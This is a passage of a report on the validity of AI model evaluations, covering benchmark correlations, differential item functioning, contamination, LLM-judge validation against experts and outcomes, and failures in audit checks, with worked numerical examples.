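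The third trait may be a product of the scoring. It rests mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching for particular strings of text. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but HarmBench uses an LLM judge and belongs to the first trait. Models may do well on the third trait partly because they phrase refusals in words that the search recognises. To check, someone could rescore the AdvBench answers with HarmBench's judge and see whether the trait still appears.

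The labels were also a poor guide to the second trait, which combines TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, with Do-Not-Answer, a test designed to measure whether models refuse harmful requests.

### Why different abilities may look the same

High correlations between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks could mean that both measure one ability, but they could also arise because large, recent models tend to beat small, old ones at nearly everything. The openly available models that Desai and colleagues tested ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They acknowledge that their analysis does not separate a model's general ability from the named concepts.

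The effect of size can be large. Suppose reasoning and knowledge scores correlate at 0.80 across a group of models, and both correlate at 0.85 with the logarithm of model size. The correlation among models of the same size, known as a partial correlation, is then

(0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.28

The two tests would rank models of different sizes similarly, but would often rank A and B in opposite orders if A and B were the same size.

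*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) finds that statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark scores often recover little more than model size. Removing the influence of size entirely would go too far, because larger models may reason better. Kearns instead proposes a method in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some measurement error. After accounting for complexity, this method fitted results from a public leaderboard better than a standard method from the social sciences. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than an existing method based on size.

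These results suggest that some demands on benchmarks are too strict. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers should first set out a theory of how abilities relate and then check benchmark scores against it. That is good advice, but the paper also says that reasoning scores should be uncorrelated with scores for distinct abilities such as social intelligence. Hardly any two useful tests would meet that requirement among models of very different sizes. Campbell and Fiske's requirement, that tests of different abilities correlate less than tests of the same ability, is more realistic.

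Two models can rank in a different order on two parts of a test even when scores on those parts are very highly correlated. Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 openly available models to all 14,042 MMLU questions in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* They estimated that ability on the science and mathematics questions correlates at 0.965 with ability on the rest. If models' scores on each part have a standard deviation of ten points, two models that tie on one part would typically differ by about 3.7 points on the other. They also found that choosing the top 50 models by total score would miss about 11 of the top 50 for science and mathematics. Some of that mismatch would occur by chance with any two parts of a test.

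They also conclude that MMLU mainly measures the recall of facts, not reasoning, but their data do not establish this. They accept that science questions can need recall, as in college biology, and that other questions can need logic, as in formal logic. Features of the questions' wording, such as the number of reasoning steps, explained only 3.6 per cent of the variation in difficulty. The study is a good reason to report the two parts of MMLU separately, but it does not show what each part measures.

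### BBQ and the difference between bias and poor reasoning

BBQ is a benchmark of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Across the 53 models, Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The correlations with reasoning benchmarks were larger in size by an average of 0.15, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.07 to 0.23. They suggest that BBQ accuracy may measure reasoning instead of bias. This matters because, according to their list of recent releases, BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

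The comparison is limited, though, because bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so even a perfect test of bias would correlate weakly with the group. BBQ could therefore correlate more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks without being a reasoning test. Desai and colleagues ran the same check on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, and found that it clearly correlated more strongly with its own group, but over-refusal benchmarks agree with one another much better than bias benchmarks do.

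A clearer reason for doubt is that BBQ's accuracy score counts a stereotyped answer and a careless one as the same mistake. An evaluator could separate the two by asking the same question about two men. A model that still picks someone at random is reasoning badly, while one that guesses only when a stereotype is available is biased. BBQ also has a bias score designed to show whether mistakes lean toward or against the stereotype, but evaluators report it less often than accuracy.

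Desai and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about DecodingTrust-Fair, which asks models to predict from details such as age, race and education whether a person earns more than $50,000. It correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, a difference of 0.14. This conclusion is more tentative than the one about BBQ because they got the hypothesis from the same correlations they used to test it. An earlier study had suggested the BBQ hypothesis.

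### Equal ability, equal chances

Correlations across many models can show that a test generally measures reasoning, but the test may still be unfair to B. A test is fair in this sense if two models with the same ability have the same chance of success on each item, which psychologists call measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, describes invariance as a necessary condition for comparing groups.

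Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, makes the idea precise. A common version predicts the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 73 per cent. θ is the only property of the model in the formula, so any two models with the same θ have the same chance on a given item. This fails when one group of models does better or worse on an item than equally able models in another group. Such an item shows differential item functioning, or DIF.

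Suppose a different test has 100 right-or-wrong items. Sixty need only a plain answer, and A and B each solve 70 per cent of them. The other 40 are similar, except that answers must follow a strict format to be marked right. A still solves 70 per cent of these, but B solves only 45 per cent.

| Items | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plain items | 42 (70%) | 42 (70%) | 0 |
| 40 strict-format items | 28 (70%) | 18 (45%) | 10 items |
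| All 100 items | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

The whole ten-point gap comes from formatting. An evaluator who reported only "70 against 60" as reasoning scores would credit A with an advantage that does not appear on any plain item.

B's extra loss on the strict items is 25 points, but there are few enough items for chance to matter. If the models' results on the same items correlate at 0.4, the 95 per cent interval is about 4 to 46 points. The strict items might also cover harder subjects on which B does especially badly. Giving both models every question in both formats would show whether the subjects or the format caused the extra loss.

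To look for DIF, an evaluator first has to estimate each model's ability, and the obvious estimate is the total score. But the strict items have already lowered B's total to 60 per cent. B scores 15 points below that on the strict items and ten points above it on the plain ones, so the plain items seem to favour B. Testers deal with this by purification, in which they remove the suspect items, estimate ability again from the rest and repeat. When ability is estimated from the plain items alone, B's expected rate is 70 per cent, and its score on the strict items is 25 points lower.

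An evaluator who trusted the strict items could use the same calculation and see B as a 45 per cent model that does surprisingly well on plain questions. A DIF analysis can detect that the two sets of items behave differently, but someone has to decide which set represents the ability. If all 100 items had required strict formatting, B would have scored 45 per cent throughout and the analysis would have flagged no items.

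Sometimes there is no trustworthy set of items to start from. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) avoids a standard DIF test for this reason when comparing versions of the same benchmark in different languages. Language affects models' overall performance, so there is no neutral estimate of ability to match the groups on.

The groups also have to differ in something other than ability. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) looked for DIF between the stronger and weaker halves of a group of students, although the method is meant to compare people of equal ability. One question produced a difference of 76.6 in log odds, whereas B's drop from 70 to 45 per cent is about 1.05. A figure as large as 76.6 means the calculation failed, so it can't be used to judge whether the question is biased.

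### How DIF affects close rankings

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested whether differential item functioning (DIF) affects the order of real models. They used published answers to five benchmarks from models in five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi). For each item, they estimated how much better or worse each family did than expected from its models' abilities. They then kept the half of the items with the smallest differences between families, weighted to preserve the benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty.

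The researchers chose items using models from half of the owners and scored models from the other half, to avoid choosing items that suited the models under test. Because any shorter test will reorder some models by chance, they also drew 1,000 random sets of the same size and mix. The table shows how often models from different families changed places when their scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point of each other.

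| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, when two models were nearly tied, the one that led on the full benchmark also led on the low-DIF items barely more than half the time. Among all pairs of models from different families, only 2.5 to 4.2 per cent switched order. On WinoGrande, using only the low-DIF items had no effect beyond that of shortening the test.

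Differences between families explain only part of the effect. Near-tied models from the same family also swapped places about ten percentage points more often on the low-DIF items than on random ones. For models from different families, the increase was larger by 6.7 to 18.0 points. No family gained on every benchmark, so the results do not suggest that these tests generally favour, say, Llama over Qwen.

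Zheng and Yang could not explain why certain items favoured certain families. Two language models labelled the content features of 250 pairs of high-DIF and ordinary items, and no feature reliably distinguished the two kinds of item. The families may also differ in real skills that the adjustment for ability missed. Zheng and Yang therefore do not claim that the low-DIF half is a better test. Their result shows that a lead of less than one point can depend on which defensible set of items the evaluator uses.

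Item response models also need more data than many AI evaluations have. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. Methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw this in practice when they used half of their models to find the 25 HarmBench items that best separated strong models from weak ones. Among the other half, those items kept only 38 per cent of their apparent power to separate models. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised the figure to 76 per cent.

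Such checks also require each model's result on every item, which a published average does not provide. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish these results, partly because they can reveal formatting effects and leaked questions.

### Questions a model has seen before

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can create a gap if it affects one model more than another. Suppose models A and B would each solve 70 per cent of questions they had not seen, but A saw 20 of a test's 100 questions in training and solves 95 per cent of those. A scores 75 and B scores 70, and the five-point gap comes from A's exposure to the test questions.

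Leaked questions can shrink the measured difference between two models even when both were equally exposed to them. Suppose model A's true success rate is 70 per cent and model B's is 60. If 20 questions on a 100-question test have leaked and both models solve 95 per cent of those, A scores 75 and B scores 67, so the ten-point gap shrinks to eight.

Evidence suggests that models have seen popular benchmarks. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Deng and colleagues in which models correctly filled in a hidden MMLU answer option more than half the time. A model can sometimes work out a missing option from the others, so this does not prove memorisation in every case. The result also does not show which of two models benefited more.

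Testing both models on new questions of the same kind provides more direct evidence about a gap between them. Suppose A falls from 80 per cent on the old questions to 68 on the new ones, and B falls from 74 to 70. Harder questions may explain why both scores fell, but would not explain why A lost 12 points and B only four. The difference would make sense if A had seen more of the old questions before, although A could also be weaker at something that the new questions happen to emphasise.

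### Format, length and refusals

Formatting problems occur in real evaluations. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks because of them. On one, Dyck, Llama 2 70B produced no answer that the scoring program could read. On another, bAbI, the instructions asked for one word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north" for a route through a building. Any model that followed the instruction got those questions wrong, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

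Small changes to the instructions can greatly affect how many of a model's answers can be scored. When Desai and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-mini on toxic comments with no examples in the prompt, the scoring program could read almost none of its answers. Adding an instruction to reply only "True" or "False" made nearly all of them readable. A comparison without that instruction would have favoured any model that gave one-word answers by default.

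Answer length is harder to deal with, because longer answers are sometimes better. In the original 0-to-5 rubric example, suppose A's answers are on average 30 words longer than B's. The evaluator compares the two models task by task and finds that each extra 100 words goes with 0.4 more points. Length would then account for 0.12 of A's 0.3-point lead, leaving 0.18.

Whether to subtract the 0.12 depends on what the extra words contain. If A repeats the question before answering it, the adjustment removes an irrelevant advantage, but if A includes a step that B leaves out, it removes part of the difference in reasoning that the evaluator wanted to measure. The evaluator would learn more about this from reading a sample of the longer answers than from the regression.

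A model that refuses to answer questions can score as low as one that doesn't know the answers. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions. If it had answered 80 per cent of the others correctly, it would have scored 26.7 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. That score would be a reasonable measure of how much hazardous information the model gives users, but a very poor measure of how much it knows.

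### When format and style are part of the ability

Whether format is part of the ability being tested depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. If another program will read the model's output, an answer in the wrong format is useless, so B's failures on the strict items are real failures. The same failures are irrelevant if a person will read the output and the claim is about reasoning. Likewise, length is part of the ability to write concise summaries, and clear explanation is part of the ability to tutor.

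Differential item functioning (DIF) alone cannot show whether a test measures the named ability equally for every model. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analysed 42,180 items from American school tests in English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. Removing the items with those words would have made the groups look more alike by leaving out part of the subject.

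If following a format is part of the named ability, the test still needs the right share of items that require it. A leads by 25 points on strict items and ties on plain ones, so its overall lead is 25 points multiplied by the share of strict items. In the example that share is 40 per cent, which gives a lead of ten points. For a company whose software requires strict formatting nine times out of ten, the lead would be 22.5 points, while a buyer who never needs strict formatting would see no difference. If the evaluator publishes the results for plain and strict items separately, both can calculate the gap for their own mix of tasks.

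## How can a gap be checked when there is no validated standard?

Without validated scores, an evaluator can still run comparisons whose results are known in advance. For example, two samples from the same model should score about the same, and an answer should score lower after someone adds a logical error to it. The table applies five such checks to the word-counting judge from the first section, which awards a hundredth of a point per word and ignores the rubric.

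| Check | What a sound judge does | Does the word-counting judge pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Score a second sample from model A | Shows no real gap | Yes, both samples are about equally long |
| Score a deliberately weakened version of A | Gives it lower marks | Yes, if the weakened version writes less |
| Plant errors in good answers | Lowers the marks | No, if the errors leave the length unchanged |
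| Hide the models' names | Gives the same marks | Yes |
| Reword the rubric | Gives the same marks | Yes |

A judge can pass most of these checks without measuring reasoning at all. They are mainly useful for exposing judges that fail them.

### Comparisons with a known answer

For the null test mentioned earlier, the evaluator has A answer the 100 tasks twice and compares the two runs with the same paired test used for A and B. If the paired test is sound, about 5 per cent of these comparisons should come out significant. One comparison is too few to check that rate. With 20 independent pairs of runs, the evaluator should expect one false alarm, and the chance of four or more is below 2 per cent if the test is sound.

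The evaluator should count these false alarms rather than compare A's lead with the size of the null gaps. Like the spread between reruns, null gaps leave out the data noise. If randomness in the answers and marks makes up half the variance of the paired differences, 95 per cent of null gaps will be within 0.17 points of zero, but a gap between A and B must reach about 0.24 to be significant. A lead of 0.2 would therefore be larger than nearly all the null gaps but still not significant.

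Anand drew two extra samples from each of twelve systems and found significant gaps in 2.5 per cent of the null comparisons, which compare samples from the same system. The samples form only 34 distinct pairs, so the figure is rough, but there is no sign of too many false alarms. This doesn't show that one judge is enough. A judge that favours system A's style favours both samples of A equally, so the bias cancels in a null comparison but affects the result when A is compared with B.

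The repeat samples and scores also have to be new. At first, the service that relayed Anand's repeat scoring requests answered 99.8 per cent of them with a stored copy of an earlier response, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand noticed only because the log recorded an identifier for each response.

A null comparison shows whether an evaluation finds differences that don't exist. To see whether it can detect a real difference, the evaluator can compare A with a weakened version, such as a smaller model from the same family or A with less time to reason. But the weakened version may not be worse. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. A weaker model may also write shorter or clumsier answers, and the judge may be reacting to that.

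Planting errors in answers, as in the experiment proposed in the first section, gives more control. Someone competent has to confirm that each edit, such as a changed sign in a calculation, makes the answer wrong, but that is much easier than deciding whether the answer deserves a 3 or a 4. Harmless edits to other answers provide a comparison, since a judge might penalise any altered text.

A tester can also vary the number of damaged answers. If each error should lower an answer's score by two points, damaging 5, 10 or 20 of A's 100 answers should lower A's average by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 points. Unlike a comparison with a much weaker model, this shows whether the judge responds to differences as small as the gap between A and B.

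Planted errors can also reveal whether the judge scores one model less accurately than the other. Suppose the evaluator plants similar errors in 50 answers from each model, and the judge lowers its mark for 40 of B's but only 30 of A's. The detection rates differ by 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 38, so the judge probably overlooks more errors in A's writing. The models' own errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, though. *Auditing the Audit* makes the related point that testers who plant faults in evaluation software have to know beforehand which faults to plant.

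### Hiding names and rewording the rubric

Raters may favour a model because of its reputation, so evaluators should hide the models' names. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each piece of code. METR warns that the reviewers may still have recognised some human-written code, because their projects had already adopted it.

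The evaluator can test how well the models' identities are hidden by asking raters to guess which model wrote each answer. With 100 answers from each model, 114 or more correct guesses out of 200 would suggest that raters can recognize the models by their style. Hiding the names does not remove a judge's preference for A's style. To measure the effect of the name alone, the evaluator can show the judge the same answers labelled once as A's and once as B's.

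Unlike re-scoring under another rule, rewording the rubric changes only how the rule is expressed. The main difficulty is writing versions that are equivalent. If five equivalent wordings give A a lead of between 0.25 and 0.35, the wording hardly matters. If the results range from a lead of 0.5 for A to a lead of 0.1 for B, the reported lead of 0.3 depends heavily on the wording used.

### Does stability indicate accuracy?

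*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) tested whether checks that don't use labels can identify accurate raters. Eleven openly available models read interview transcripts from 189 adults and estimated each person's score on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire the adults had filled in. It scores eight symptoms of depression from 0 to 3 each, and a total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen.

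Lin created 880 raters by varying the wording of the instructions, the answer format, how much of the conversation the model saw, and how its answers became a score. Lin measured each rater's accuracy by its AUC, which here is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen person with a positive screen above a randomly chosen person without one. The values ranged from 0.34, worse than guessing, to 0.88.

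The table shows how strongly three label-free checks correlated with accuracy among the 660 raters that scored the symptoms separately. The figures in brackets come from 86 new interviews.

| Check | All raters | Raters using the same model (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency across the eight symptoms | 0.02 (−0.06) | 0.51 (0.34) |
| Agreement across rewordings | 0.71 (0.67) | 0.67 (0.59) |
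| Agreement between repeat runs | 0.76 | Not reported |

Across the whole group of raters, internal consistency did not predict accuracy. The median Cronbach's alpha was 0.91, which would normally look excellent, but a halo effect can make the eight marks consistent whether or not they are right. Consistency was somewhat informative, though, for comparing versions of the same model.

Agreement across rewordings was a much better guide, and agreement between repeat runs was at least as good. This is probably because a rater that barely distinguishes between people gives mostly noise, so its scores are neither repeatable nor accurate.

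Lin then used rewording to choose a rater, picking the version of each model whose ratings agreed most across wordings. On the new interviews, the chosen version beat the model's median version for nine of the 11 models. But it beat a plain default, which used the questionnaire's own wording and answered in digits, for only five of the 11. Most of the gain came from avoiding versions that answered in letters. In those versions, reversing the order of the letters changed the share of people who screened positive by a median of 21 percentage points. Checking agreement across rewordings can therefore help identify a poor rater, but in this study it did not find one better than a sensible default.

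The result may not carry over to judges of AI outputs, for several reasons. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and gave their ratings without writing out any reasoning, and Lin accepts that leading models may behave differently. The raters' accuracy also varied very widely, which makes correlations with accuracy easier to find. Among five competent judges, the correlation could be much weaker. Three of the five wordings changed how the model was supposed to assess people, for instance by telling it to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent, so they weren't simple paraphrases.

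The most important difference is that Lin measured whether raters put people in the right order, whereas the gap between A and B depends on whether a judge is biased towards one model. Such a bias can survive every rewording. Lin's raters shared a similar bias towards flagging people who talked more, even after allowing for those people's questionnaire scores (a partial correlation of 0.25). When accurate raters each had to select the same number of people, they disagreed with one another on 18 per cent of participants and with the questionnaire on 24 per cent. Part of their agreement therefore came from departing in the same way from the questionnaire, which is itself a self-report and not a diagnosis.

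### Checking a judge against experts

An evaluator who has access to experts can ask them to score a sample of the answers, then compare their scores with the LLM judge's. Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, made this kind of comparison using four collections of answers that people had already scored (*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, 2026). They tested five ways of instructing the judge. The table shows results for three of them with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, as a percentage of the scale.

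| What the judge scored | Original rubric in one request | Rubric rewritten by a model | Instructions tuned on artificial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Answers to harmful requests | 9.8% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| Attempts to order DNA | 3.8% | 13.3% | 18.8% |

The simplest method did best or close to best every time. On harmful requests, the same model's error more than quadrupled when its instructions changed. Evaluators therefore need to validate the exact combination of model and instructions they plan to use, and repeat the check when either changes.

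An error of 13.4 per cent is 0.67 points on a 0-to-5 scale, more than twice A's lead. Random errors of that size would largely average out over 100 tasks, but a consistent bias towards one model would not. If a judge gave each of A's answers 0.15 points too many and each of B's 0.15 too few, its error would be only 3 per cent, lower than any in the table, but it would create the entire 0.3-point gap between two equal models. The figures from Dev and colleagues can't be used to rule this out because they pool all the answers in each collection. Even separate figures for the biology answers wouldn't help, because those answers all came from one model.

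As with pass-or-fail scoring, the correction has to be separate for each model. On a rubric scale, it uses the judge's average overscoring (its score minus the experts' score):

corrected gap = judge's gap − (overscoring of A − overscoring of B)

If the judge overscores A by 0.20 and B by 0.05, correcting for this reduces the gap from 0.30 to 0.15. But if the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the correction alone has a margin of error of about 0.31 with 50 expert-scored answers from each model. With 100 from each, the margin is 0.22, but the experts would have scored the entire test, so the evaluator would no longer need the judge. A margin of 0.1 would take about 490 expert-scored answers from each model.

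Fewer labels can be enough to adjust a pass mark. Lin used 40 labelled participants to reset each rater's threshold, which raised average accuracy from 61 to 75 per cent and cut disagreement between raters from 40 to 20 per cent. The remaining disagreement was about which people to flag. Moving a threshold cannot resolve that, because it leaves each rater's ranking unchanged. A correction can also fail in a new setting. When Lin subtracted each rater's average error in the original interviews from its scores on new interviews, the median share of people flagged fell from 51 to 23 per cent, below the questionnaire's 34 per cent.

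Nonexperts may be a poor substitute for experts. In a small pilot by Dev and colleagues, nonexperts had an average error of 15.9 per cent on the essays and 18.7 per cent on the biology answers, both higher than GPT-4.1's. Using their scores to check GPT-4.1 as a judge would have meant checking it against a less accurate standard. However, only three people took part in each task, and the difference in biology was no longer significant after allowing for individual graders.

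The usual method of validation also assumes that each answer has one correct score. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when several scores are defensible. Evaluators normally make each person choose one score, treat the majority's choice as correct, and select the AI judge that matches it most often. But forced choices reflect both people's opinions and how they tend to choose when undecided. Suppose 30 per cent of people consider a comment toxic, 30 per cent consider it harmless, and 40 per cent find both answers reasonable. Without any change in these opinions, the share of votes for "toxic" could be 66 per cent if nine in ten of the undecided choose it, or 34 per cent if only one in ten do.

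This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. For example, 60 out of 100 answers might have one right score, while the other 40 could reasonably get a 3 or a 4. If people must pick one score, most give those 40 a 4. One judge scores the 60 clear answers correctly and gives the other 40 a 3, so it matches the majority 60 per cent of the time. A second judge gives the 40 a 4 but gets 20 of the clear answers wrong, so it matches 80 per cent of the time. An evaluator using the usual method would choose the second judge, even though it gives 20 unreasonable scores and the first gives none. If people had marked every score they considered reasonable, the first judge would have been right every time.

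Guerdan and colleagues found that this problem can be serious in practice. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34 per cent worse than the one selected by theirs. This result comes from one dataset and concerns the choice of a judge, so it doesn't show how much a gap between two models would change.

### Checking scores against outcomes outside the test

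Experts who apply a rubric can still repeat its errors. An external criterion avoids this by using an outcome that doesn't depend on the rubric. For SWE-bench Verified, METR's study used the judgments of maintainers, who decide which changes their software projects accept. They reviewed 296 code changes written by five models, and 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers' decisions are also inconsistent. To measure this, METR had them judge 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent became 50. Approval rates averaged 35 percentage points below the test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it.

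The adjustment is imprecise because the 68 per cent comes from only 47 human changes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent, so an unadjusted 34 per cent could become anything from 42 to 62. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. Dividing every model's rate by the same number keeps the models in the same order but widens each gap between them by nearly 50 per cent.

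For comparing models, the differences among the five matter more than the average shortfall. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, yet maintainers approved hardly any more of Opus's work. On many of the tasks where Opus improved, its work passed the tests but failed on code quality. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were almost level on the tests, with 61 and 63 passes, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The test scores seem to have overstated Opus's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet and missed GPT-5's weakness in code quality. With about 60 reviewed changes per model, though, two approval rates near 50 per cent must differ by about 18 points for the difference to be significant.

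METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this, maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected valid code. A sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 19 per cent. The tests can make such errors because, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, developers write them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. If the tests wrongly reject one model's code more often than another's, METR's approval rates are biased against that model too.

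The setting was also not fully realistic, because the models had one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor could revise the code after a review. METR says better prompting might fix many of the problems. All five models date from 2024 and 2025.

A maintainer's approval does not directly measure benefit to users. METR notes that its study in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed open-source developers down, at a time when leading models could solve 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. Scores in that range therefore did not guarantee that the tools saved time. The finding does not show whether a higher-scoring model helps people more than a lower-scoring one.

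To test that for A and B, the evaluator could randomly assign each real job to one of the models, hide the models' names, and record how often users accept the work. If users would accept 70 per cent of A's work and 60 per cent of B's, the evaluator would need about 350 jobs per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The result would apply only to A and B. The evaluator would need many pairs of models to find out whether benchmark gaps generally predict gaps in users' results, because a benchmark could rank one pair correctly by luck.

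### When the check itself fails

A faulty check can make a bad evaluation look sound. *Auditing the Audit* describes five such failures in its own checks, which tested safety benchmarks by editing the questions. Edits to format or wording should not change the scores, but edits to the relevant meaning usually should. The table gives an example of each failure.

| Failure | What happened | How it looked |
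|---|---|---|
| The edits never reached the scorer | New labels for answer options went into one program, but the scorer built its questions in another | Scores seemed unaffected by the labels |
| The program could not read the answers | It read 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | The model seemed sensitive to format |
| The scorer broke the benchmark's rules | It counted the more stereotyped of two sentences as correct | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant a near-total preference for stereotypes |
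| The error calculation ignored pairing | It resampled original and edited questions separately | The confidence interval was unreliable |
| The statistic did not suit the benchmark | It rewarded changed answers where a fair model should not change | A fair model and a broken benchmark looked the same |

An evaluator who rewords a rubric could easily make the first mistake. If the judge keeps reading the old version, its scores will stay the same, and the evaluator will conclude that wording doesn't matter.

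The most instructive case involved ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise toxic statements. It arose during the repair of another fault. The new scorer was supposed to compare the probabilities a model gave to two answers, toxic and non-toxic. But it requested only the 50 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), and for most statements neither answer was among them. The scorer then defaulted to the more common category, whatever the model had predicted.

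Edits to format and wording therefore changed the score by exactly zero. Edits to the meaning changed it by 0.2, only because they changed the correct answer while the scorer's fallback stayed the same. The audit summarised such results in a ratio:

ratio = change after edits to meaning / change after edits to format or wording

The formula divides by the larger of the format and wording changes, or by 0.01 if both are smaller than that, to avoid dividing by zero. A value above 1 was meant to show that scores depended more on meaning than on form. Here the formula gives 0.2/0.01, or 20, which looks outstanding even though the scores depended little on the model. The audit had a rule against reporting ratios with such small denominators, but only an inspection of the probabilities for individual items revealed the cause.

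The study covered two small models and five benchmarks, with 200 items from each. It shows that such failures happen but doesn't measure how often. An evaluator can guard against some of them by running each check on a case that should fail, such as a judge that assigns scores at random. If the random judge passes the rewording check, the check is faulty.

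## When may an unvalidated difference be reported or acted on?

Evaluators often have to publish a result, and buyers have to choose a model, before anyone has finished validating the scoring criteria. There are three main views on what they may do in the meantime with a gap such as A's 3.9 against B's 3.6. One is that nobody should use the scores until someone has validated them. Another is that the evidence only has to match the claim, so a modest claim needs less evidence. The third is that readers can often trust the order of models on a benchmark even when they can't trust the scores.

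### Validation before use

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) take the first view in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They argue that evaluators must validate their measurements, and the instruments that produced them, before using the results. They distinguish the loose idea people have in mind from an explicit definition of it, and both from the rubrics, instructions and programs used to measure it.

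The main example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first chooses the groups, then lists the patterns of language that count as demeaning, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and then writes instructions for raters. Each step can go wrong separately. People with disabilities might object that the list omits calling them "inspirational", which would be a fault in the definition. If an audit found that a bug left one pattern out of the total, the fault would be in the instrument.

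Without a written definition, it is hard to tell these faults apart. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, gave crowdworkers only a general description of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. If model A repeats more true generalisations than model B, the gap between their scores depends partly on what the workers decided, and collecting more of the same data would not settle whether such generalisations should count.

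*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further, concluding that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they systematically lack construct validity, or evidence for it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which is about attacks on AI systems, argues that giving two systems the same test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Using the same test wasn't sufficient in the previous example, where both models faced the same strict-format items but only B lost marks for formatting.

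Applied strictly, though, this rule would forbid nearly every comparison people make today. Two of the checks that Wallach and colleagues recommend compare a new instrument with validated ones, but Desai and colleagues, a group that includes Wallach, found few if any validated instruments. Evaluators also need scores from an unvalidated test to validate it.

Wallach and colleagues are more flexible than the rule suggests. They accept that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, and they ask for more evidence when the stakes are high. They answer the objection that existing evaluations "kind of work" by saying that this is no longer good enough now that people use these systems in so many real settings. Their reply is strong when a hospital is choosing a diagnostic tool, but weaker when a researcher is deciding which of two prototypes to develop first.

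### Evidence in proportion to the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the claim that it can answer textbook linear algebra questions needs little further evidence, but the claim that it has reached expert human reasoning needs much more, since such reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability.

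They distinguish claims about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from claims about a construct. The table applies this distinction to GPQA, the set of difficult science questions.

| Claim based on GPQA scores | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|
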